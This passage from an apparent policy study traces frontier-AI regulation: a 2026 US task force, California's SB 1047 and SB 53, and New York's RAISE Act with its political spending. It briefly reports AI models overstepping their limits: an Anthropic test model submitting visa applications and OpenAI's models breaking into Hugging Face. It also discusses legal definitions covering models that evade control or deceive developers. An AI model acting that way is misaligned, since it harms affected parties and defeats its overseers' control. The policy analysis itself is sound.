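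The full-strength warning did appear in a legal document that month, but a company wrote it, not a legislator or official. In a leaked prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a Reuters report that Basu cites. Companies that sell shares have to disclose serious risks and can be sued for leaving one out, so Anthropic may have included the warning as much for legal protection as out of conviction.

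### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump named the leaders of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice-chairs include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, an under-secretary of defence.

Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, a State Department spokesman said (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or a failure to take responsibility. No statute backs this warning, but the leaders run agencies that can investigate companies or buy from them. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems (Stan, 2026, *Super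 Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), it also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". These resemble the three examples in the definition that Trump had repealed, but by 2026 all three were common in company policies and foreign rules, so the Force need not have taken them from Biden's order. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting.

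Most of the main proposals in the 2023 papers by Anderljung, Shevlane and their colleagues have come back in some form, but without legal force.

| Proposal in the 2023 papers | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 | Accord and Force, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Companies had to report results | Voluntary, for cyber capabilities only | Companies promise to monitor cyber, biological and chemical risks |
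| Tests of alignment | No separate duty | None | Companies promise to monitor it |
| Information for the government before release | Compulsory | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | No new duty |
| Reports of incidents | No separate duty | None | Planned warning system |
| Checks by outsiders | Not required | By the government, if the developer agrees | Companies promise to hire an auditor |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | Replaced with a classified capability test | None |
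| Licensing | None | Ruled out | None |

The meaning of "alignment" has also narrowed. In the research papers it covers whether a model's aims match what people want. After the Force met the six companies on 3 December to set dates, the White House said that they would monitor alignment "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor can check for unauthorised access much more easily than for hidden goals, but a model that never breaks into anything could still deceive its developer.

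By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. These commitments remain voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

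## California: from the vetoed SB 1047 to the enacted SB 53

By the time AI companies made promises to the White House in 2026, which have no legal force, California had already put some similar duties into law. State Senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take care to prevent catastrophes and allowed the state to sue them if they did not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later, he signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and follow them.

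### Dinners, an outline and three sponsors

Wiener represents San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. In an interview on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), he recalled that people at AI companies and start-ups had drawn him into "a series of dinners and salons". They worried that the public was relying on non-binding pledges, and the first version of the bill came out of those conversations.

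In September 2023 Wiener published an outline bill, SB 294, to invite comments. It would require developers of the largest models to disclose which dangers they tested for, how they would respond to warning signs, and when they would consider it dangerous to add new capabilities. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, his office's announcement, names the Alignment Research Center as a consultant on the bill and quotes its founder, Paul Christiano, in support. Christiano had co-authored Shevlane and colleagues' paper, published that May. The announcement called the approach "responsible scaling", and Anthropic published the first company policy under that name the same month. The named adviser, the distinctive phrase and the timing are strong evidence that the researchers' proposals reached Wiener directly.

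SB 1047 followed in February 2024 with three sponsors. In California, sponsors are outside groups that promote a bill and often help write it. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, the announcement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, lists them as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the organisation behind the extinction statement; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California, which particularly welcomed the bill's plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The announcement does not say who drafted the bill.

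In their briefing for senators, staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) quoted the pause letter at length and the extinction statement in full. They also reminded senators that the legislature had endorsed the Asilomar Principles in 2018. AI researchers had drawn up these principles in 2017 at the place where the biologists met in 1975, and one principle describes the risks of AI as potentially "catastrophic or existential". California's legislators had therefore endorsed the idea of catastrophic AI risk before SB 1047, though in a nonbinding resolution. In the bill's findings, they wrote more mildly of "novel threats to public safety and security".

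### What the first version required

Wiener said the bill drew heavily on President Biden's executive order, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*. The bill's text supports him, since it used the order's threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" and its figure of 10^20 operations a second for computing clusters. To allow for better training methods, the bill also covered models likely to perform as well as those above the 10^26 threshold.

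In the version of March 2024, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, or come close to having one, even after other people had modified it. A capability was hazardous if it made one of the following much easier to cause:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
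- at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously in a way that would be criminal if a person did it
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

Biden's order had treated the evasion of human control as a danger in itself. SB 1047's drafters turned it into a test that a court could apply, based on whether the model had done something criminal and how much damage it had caused. A model that evaded its developer's control without hurting anyone would probably not have met that test.

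A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model if it had defences against theft, the ability to shut the model down completely, and a written safety and security protocol that specified its tests. It would have to stop if an unreasonable risk remained. Developers would have to certify their determinations to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones, even if the violation had caused no harm. Cloud companies would have to identify customers who bought enough computing to train such a model.

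Wiener has since answered complaints that he wrote the bill in secret. He says he sent the outline and a draft to investors and future opponents, who mostly ignored them. He remembers three months of near silence after he introduced the bill. This is a slight exaggeration, because committee staff recorded opposition from a coalition of industry associations in time for a hearing on 2 April.

### The amendments of August 2024

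After early criticism, Wiener changed the rules on shutdown and on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The largest changes came in August, after Anthropic (2024) wrote to a committee chair on 23 July that it could support the bill if legislators narrowed it. Under its proposal, developers would have to publish a safety plan, but the state would not dictate the plan's contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could punish a company mainly for failing to publish or follow its plan, or for lying about it. After a catastrophe, a poor plan would make the developer more likely to be liable.

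In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin explained the amendments on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund but only sometimes indicated who had requested them. Anthropic's letter shows who requested many of the others.

| Provision | Who wanted it changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties before any harm | Anthropic | Allowed only for an imminent threat; the attorney general could still seek a court order |
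| Frontier Model Division | Anthropic, and others who feared excessive overheads | Abolished; an existing agency took over its main duties, overseen by a board of nine |
| Certificates under penalty of perjury | Anthropic | Replaced with statements of compliance |
| "Reasonable assurance" that a model was safe | Anthropic, which objected to setting such standards in advance | Became "reasonable care", judged partly by the quality of the safety plan |
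| Uniform prices for computing and models | Start-ups and larger companies, including Anthropic | Removed |
| Safety plans filed with the new agency | Anthropic | Developers would publish a redacted version |
| Duties for people who modify a model | Open-source developers and Anthropic | None for anyone spending under $10 million on the changes |
| Deletion of a model as a legal remedy | Anthropic | No longer mentioned |
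| Identity checks on cloud customers | Anthropic | Kept |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Anthropic, which wanted 15 days | Kept |

Other companies may have made the same requests in private, so the table cannot show that Anthropic alone caused the changes. Wiener also made changes that Anthropic had not requested, such as making the state's rules for outside auditors binding. The final bill still allowed penalties for imminent threats and court orders before any harm, so Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, was wrong when it complained that the attorney general could now sue only after a catastrophe.

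In a second letter, on 21 August, Dario Amodei of Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the company's version. He thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain.

### The arguments over SB 1047

Supporters said the bill mostly required what companies had already promised. Sixteen companies had agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish frontier safety frameworks. Amodei pointed out that some developers still had no such framework, and that nothing prevented a company from misdescribing its framework or test results. He expected serious misuse of AI in biology or cyberattacks within perhaps one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time. Geoffrey Hinton wanted "legislation with real teeth", and Yoshua Bengio called the bill a major step towards what he had recommended to legislators.

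Anthropic also argued that a developer should answer for what other people do with its model, because it can train the model to refuse harmful requests. Courts do not blame a laptop's manufacturer when a terrorist uses the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer could not have prevented it. The argument is good for models that run on a developer's own computers but weaker for downloadable models, because people who download a model can train the refusals away.

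The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies attacked the way the bill selected models, telling the committee that the threshold would be obsolete within a year and that small models could be more dangerous than large ones. In a letter published by the software trade association SIIA (2024), a coalition said the subject was a federal matter. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) predicted that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's technological lead.

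The most detailed criticism came from Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she told Wiener that nobody yet had standard tests for whether a model could cause the dangers listed in the bill, which it later called "critical harms". She thought the bill neglected demonstrable problems, such as discrimination and deepfakes, in favour of hypothetical ones. She also feared that developers would stop publishing models if they were liable for misuse, and that no entrepreneur would build on a model that its maker could switch off.

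Lofgren was right about the tests, and the EU's drafters had run into the same problem. Her claim that developers would have to "adhere" to guidance that did not yet exist was weaker, because Anthropic's letter two weeks earlier had described only a duty to consider it. The final bill also required a shutdown capability only for models the developer controlled, which excluded downloaded copies. Her objection about liability was stronger. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) made the original developer take reasonable care over copies that other people had modified cheaply, but a developer who has published a model cannot supervise or recall those copies.

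Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in Congress wrote to Newsom on 15 August. Four days later Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had improved the bill but still opposed it. They argued that a state law could do little about weapons because people in California could download a model published elsewhere. They wanted governments to control the physical materials instead. Such controls would help against pathogens and nuclear weapons, but they have no equivalent for cyberattacks. Both supported CalCompute and whistleblower protection, and Wiener would begin his next bill with those two parts.

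### Newsom's veto

SB 1047 passed each house by about three to one, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, but Newsom vetoed it.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of large systems. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. But he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

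The first objection suggests a law that covers more models, while the complaint about basic functions suggests lighter duties for the models already covered. Newsom later signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also ignores where a system is deployed, so the method of selecting models cannot have been decisive. SB 53 did differ from SB 1047 in how much it demanded of companies and how strongly they opposed it.

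It is less clear who persuaded Newsom to veto the bill. In Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporter of the bill describes Andreessen Horowitz's campaign against it as the most public but doubts that it had the most political influence. Wiener said polls showed nearly 80 per cent support across the state. His interviewer, Kevin Frazier, was sceptical of such polls because most respondents know little about the subject.

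### The working group and "trust but verify"

When he announced the veto, Newsom said that experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. Three people led the resulting Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a Berkeley dean; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Wiener described two of the panel's members as opponents of SB 1047 and one as more sympathetic. Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair for the EU's code of practice, was a lead writer of the group's report.

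The final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared in June 2025. It strongly emphasized transparency and reporting, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Anthropic summed up the report's approach as "trust but verify". Under such a policy, companies choose their own precautions but must disclose them, and incident reports and whistleblowers help outsiders check whether the disclosures are true.

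Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January with only CalCompute and the whistleblower provisions, and had said he would consider adding more once the group reported. In July he added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. Encode and Economic Security California Action were again sponsors, this time with the Secure AI Project (California Legislature, 2025). Legislators narrowed the bill in September, and Anthropic endorsed it.

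Anthropic contrasted SB 53 with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". That phrase fits the early versions of SB 1047 better than the version Newsom vetoed, which, as Amodei said at the time, left the details of the safety plan "up to" the companies.

### What SB 53 requires

The database AGORA reproduces the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

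- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form, lawful federal activities, and falls in share prices. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold for human harm at more than 100 deaths, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

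The threshold for catastrophic harm has fallen again since the 2023 papers. California's casualty threshold is at least 200 times lower than the one in Shevlane and colleagues' definition of extreme risk. It counts serious injuries as well as deaths, and an industrial accident could reach it.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk explicitly includes evading control, which SB 1047's drafters had replaced with a test based on crimes. The closest earlier wording is "evasion of human control or oversight" in Biden's executive order. The legislature's findings also mention risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", with loss of control as an example. These two categories match headings in the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025. The working group cited that report, so SB 53's drafters probably got the phrase through the group, although they could also have taken it directly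 from the report.

A frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun to. The count includes later training. A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations at first and another 3 × 10^25 in refinement reaches

8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26,

and is over the line. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates.

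Large developers must write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework" in the law. The framework must explain how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, responds to it, uses outside assessors, guards unreleased models and would handle an incident. It must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

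Under the statute, smaller developers must publish only basic facts about each model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Wiener said in the interview that they disclose a shorter version of their safety policy, but the statute doesn't require one. Like larger developers, they must report incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If lives are in imminent danger, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as an injury caused by a model that is out of control. The fourth requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.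 Of all the clauses in the statute, this one most clearly reflects the argument that a capable system might conceal what it is doing.

SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees responsible for assessing or managing catastrophic risks if they report a substantial danger, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 per cent of any large developer's annual revenue. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million in computing could have been up to $10 million.

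### The two texts compared

| Provision | SB 1047 as passed in 2024 | SB 53 as signed in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Over 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Kept, with a different money test |
| Harm | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Kept, with a higher damage figure |
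| Safety plan | Published and followed | Published and followed | Kept |
| Reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Release despite unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No rule | Dropped |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Developer explains how it uses outside assessors | Weakened |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Mostly weakened |
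| Whistleblowers | All employees, and contractors who work on the risks | Employees who manage the risks | Weakened |
| Risks from internal use | Covered by the general duties | Regular summaries to the state | New report |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation | Weakened |
| Updates to the threshold | By regulation | Recommended to the legislature | Weakened |
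| Identity checks on cloud customers | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| CalCompute | Planned | Planned | Kept |

Wiener said that SB 1047 was a liability law, which "didn't fly", and that SB 53 is a transparency law. In *AISN #63*, the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm had sponsored SB 1047, called SB 53 that bill's "weaker sequel".

SB 53 closely resembles the framework that Anthropic proposed in July 2024. It includes the published plans, the penalties for dishonesty and the 15-day deadline, but omits liability after a catastrophe, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. Amodei had warned Newsom that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk little more than public disapproval. The penalty for breaking one's own plan may make this worse by giving companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic still endorsed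 the law. It already had a published plan, so it had to change little to comply, and the law also bound its competitors. Some critics think that warnings of catastrophe serve AI companies more generally.

### Expert advice or political cover

Events in California superficially matched Peter Haas's theory of epistemic communities. Newsom asked for evidence, Wiener waited for a panel of respected academics to supply a report, and legislators cited the report in the statute.

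The working group added few new ideas to the law. Safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the compute threshold had all been in SB 1047, and two months before Newsom announced the group, Anthropic had proposed limiting early enforcement to transparency. The earlier network around Christiano, Bengio and the Center for AI Safety fits Haas's description better, because its members shared both a causal belief and a policy aim, while the working group was divided over SB 1047 from the start.

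The panel showed which parts of the old bill people on both sides could accept. Wiener could reintroduce those parts as advice from the governor's own experts, and Newsom could sign them without appearing to reverse his veto. MultiState made a similar guess at the time, that the report "perhaps gave the green light" to Wiener. This gave both politicians cover, even if the experts were sincere and didn't intend it. Without the panel, Wiener would probably still have passed the whistleblower provisions, which even Lofgren supported, but the duties to publish plans and report incidents would have been much less certain to pass.

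Paul Sabatier's account of coalitions also fits well. Two of SB 53's three sponsors had also sponsored SB 1047, and they gave up liability, audits and the shutdown requirement while keeping their core belief that the law should treat catastrophe from AI as a distinct danger. There is less evidence that their opponents changed their minds. The industry may have accepted SB 53 simply because it required so little.

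### The first year in force

The duties have applied since January 2026, but there is little public information about compliance, partly because SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risks and whistleblowers' complaints from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must produce their first anonymised reports on 1 January 2027, and the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by the same date. Until then, outsiders can compare a company's published framework with its published reports, but they cannot check either against what happened inside the company.

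Before the law took effect, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General". ARI campaigns for stronger federal rules, so it had a reason to stress the law's weaknesses, but the text of the law supports this prediction. It does not require a regulator to inspect models or an auditor to check whether a company follows its plan.

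The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows how much the definition of an incident matters. Nobody reported deaths or injuries, and the damage was far below $1 billion. SB 53 would therefore have required OpenAI to report the break-in only if the models had deceived the company to get around its controls and had materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 1047's broader definition, which included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, would have been easier to apply.

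The gap came from one of the bill's final changes, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as reducing some categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm". Legislators had accepted the researchers' claim that a model might escape its developer's control, but the state will usually learn of an escape only after someone has been hurt.

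## New York's RAISE Act and whose interests the risk argument serves

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act three months before California's governor signed SB 53. Unlike SB 53, the bill included a ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul then persuaded the sponsors to rewrite the bill around California's text. When its main author ran for Congress, groups with ties to rival AI companies spent about $27 million on the race, some to defeat him and others to elect him. That split makes New York a good place to test critics' frequent claim that warnings of catastrophe serve the AI industry.

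### Drafts and edits

Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act in the State Assembly, and Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the Senate. Bores, a Democrat who represents part of Manhattan, has a master's degree in computer science and worked in technology for nearly a decade. He wrote the first draft in August 2024, a month before SB 1047 was vetoed, although people often describe the RAISE Act as that bill's successor. In Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025), he said he had sent the draft to all the major developers, collected their edits, and done the same with a second draft in December. The sponsors published the bill in March 2025 and amended it in May and June.

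Bores said in *The RAISE Act*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that he had accepted "probably 90%" of the industry's edits. The interview took place about a month before the vote, so he had a reason to sound accommodating. He listed four duties for developers: write a safety plan, have a third party review it, report serious incidents, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Of these, the bill that passed in June contained only the safety plan and incident reporting. It is unclear who wanted the other two removed.

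Bores said the bill was a response to AI companies not keeping to the spirit of their 2023 promises to the White House. Transformer reported this in *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, which also describes the campaign against the bill. Much of the bill's wording came from California's SB 1047, including the terms "critical harm" and "safety and security protocol." The bill also uses SB 1047's compute threshold, which came from Biden's executive order.

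There is less evidence that researchers influenced the bill directly. A press release on the New York State Senate website mentions "losing control over general-purpose AI" and links to the *International AI Safety Report*, but the sponsors issued it after the bill had passed. By 2025 legislators were also getting these ideas from one another. Bores said that lawmakers from about six states who were working on frontier models shared a group text.

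The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group, listed itself, Encode AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as supporters of the RAISE Act. Encode had also sponsored both California bills. The campaigners appealed to parents, although the bill has no provisions about children. In *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025), the senator asked whether people would let their child ride in a car without a seatbelt. The Tech Oversight Project reported that more than 150 parents signed a letter to Hochul in December.

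The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. The trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress asked Hochul to veto the act. The AI Alliance objected that it would make open-source developers liable for "scenarios they cannot prevent". The version that passed partly met this objection, because harm done by another person counted only if the developer could have foreseen it and reasonably prevented it. But a court might have decided that a developer could have prevented the harm by not publishing the model.

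### What passed, and what Hochul signed

On 12 June 2025 the bill passed the Senate by 58 votes to 1 and the Assembly by 119 to 22, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required large developers to publish a safety plan and to keep records of their tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. The ban on deploying a dangerous model also covered use inside the company, apart from training and testing. A company can train a cheap model on the outputs of an expensive one, a method called distillation, and get similar abilities with far fewer operations. To close this loophole, the bill also covered distilled copies of frontier models if the computing for them cost more than $5 million.

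In New York a governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it in the next session. Hochul wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that her opening offer copied California's SB 53 almost word for word. Bores had once used this method himself, copying a California law on employees' inventions exactly, and technology companies had supported his bill because it gave them no extra work.

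Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) repeals everything the legislature passed in June 2025 and replaces it with a new text, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Provision | New York bill, June 2025 | California's SB 53 | New York law from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing; some distilled copies | Over 10^26 operations | As in California |
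| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | As in California |
| Harm | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion | As in California |
| Evading human control | Something tests must look for | One form of catastrophic risk | As in California |
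| Release despite unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No rule | No rule |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower protection | None | For employees who manage the risks | None |
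| Who receives reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

The sponsors considered the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents a victory, but the final law applies it to fewer events than their June bill did. The June bill counted a model acting without a user's request, or the theft or escape of its weights, as a safety incident if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The final law uses California's narrower definition, which mostly requires actual harm. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face under the June bill, but might not have to report a similar one under the final law.

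New York's law goes further than California's on supervision. The new office can write rules and ask for more reports without a new law. Large developers must register with it, name their main owners and pay its costs. Gounardes called the law "the strongest law in the country", which is accurate on supervision and speed of reporting, but not on whistleblower protection.

Hochul's reasons for choosing the new text are less clear than its source. Andrews, writing for the privacy association IAPP, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, and Bores said some in the industry had presented SB 53 as a ceiling. Even without lobbying, a governor could want two large states to have the same rules because that saves companies work.

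### The race for Congress

In November 2025 Leading the Future named Bores as its first target. The group is a super PAC, so it can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Its donors include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and Andreessen Horowitz, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Fortune (2026) reported that the group says it supports regulation of AI but wants Congress to take the lead.

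Anthropic funded the other side, giving $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit tied to three super PACs that favour AI safety rules, according to campaign filings collected by Transformer. The company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Its employees gave another $263,000 directly to Bores's campaign. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports that one of them was at first the only donor to another pro-Bores super PAC. A separate group, Guardrails Alliance, had raised $5 million and also bought advertisements for Bores (Wimbish, 2026, *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC*).

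Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher on 23 June 2026, by 35.0 per cent to 39.1. According to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, groups with ties to Anthropic spent $19.26 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent $8.15 million opposing him. The Intercept's lower total of $21.3 million covers only the Leading the Future and Public First networks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

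The AI money on Bores's side was more than twice the AI money against him. A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent another $10 million promoting Lasher, which made spending on the two sides roughly equal. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), so the result does not show that voters rejected the law. Leading the Future may have wanted mainly to frighten other politicians, as Bores warned at the time.

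If so, the later results weakened the threat. By one count on Rep. Ted Lieu's official website, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed won their primaries, as did ten of the eleven Public First Action backed. A high win rate is weak evidence of influence when a group can choose candidates who are likely to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money crypto and AI super PACs spent on competitive races in November supported losing candidates. The AI super PACs' largest general-election bet also failed (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

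### The charge against the warnings

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives draw attention to dangers that have not happened so that discrimination and deepfakes look minor. He compares them to cigarette companies, which asked for more research when faced with evidence that their product killed people. He points out that executives who called for a pause in March 2023 did not pause, and that Ursula von der Leyen praised voluntary rules seconds after repeating the extinction statement in her September speech. Bores uses the cigarette comparison for the opposite purpose. He wants to stop AI companies from hiding their own test results, as cigarette makers did.

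Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives hatched a secret plan, and the charge is stronger without one. Even if everyone who signed the extinction statement meant it, legislators have little time, and the hours they spend on future machines can't go to biased hiring software. A warning that a product could end civilisation also makes the product seem powerful and its developers look like the only people able to control it. The rules that follow call for safety plans and tests, which the largest companies can easily afford. Companies can then move policy in their favour just by publicising the warnings that suit them more than the rest.

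People with very different politics make similar charges. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future said Anthropic and its investors would spend millions to send Bores to Congress. The conservative Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* describes a network of effective altruist donors and people behind Anthropic that pursues a regulatory agenda against the Trump administration. Most of the $43 billion is money that donors have promised but not yet spent. The political giving it includes is $611 million, about 1.4 per cent of the total.

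### What the companies fought

Many AI companies and their investors opposed laws based on the warnings, which suggests that the warnings were not simply good for business. Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman paid to fight Bores, OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, and in Brussels several large companies resisted binding rules for general-purpose models.

A critic can reply that companies want the warnings without the laws, which fits some of the record better. Altman and Hassabis signed a statement that committed them to nothing specific, and two months later the leading companies made voluntary promises at the White House. But companies could not control what legislators did with the idea of catastrophic risk, and the EU, California and New York all imposed legal duties based on it.

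The charge of self-interest fits Anthropic better than its competitors, because laws like SB 53 require them to do what Anthropic already did. A company that sells itself as careful also benefits when buyers worry about safety. But spending $40 million to hurt rivals through the RAISE Act would be a poor investment, since the law's largest penalty is $3 million. The spending makes more sense if Anthropic expects stricter federal rules, if its leaders believe what they say about risk, or both.

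Donations by staff suggest that belief in the risk plays some part. According to Mission Local, OpenAI employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to support Scott Wiener's run for Congress, although the company's leaders had opposed his bill. Many of the largest individual donors at OpenAI appear to work on safety, so they may also have wanted their own field to grow.

### Whether extinction crowds out other concerns

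Studies of public opinion, such as Hoes and Gilardi's experiments in Britain and the United States, do not support the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's current harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim into steps, including whether political leaders neglect current problems because they are legislating for future ones. It finds most of the claim unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns has held steady or grown. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people paid more attention to everything about AI after ChatGPT's release, and attention to discrimination might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

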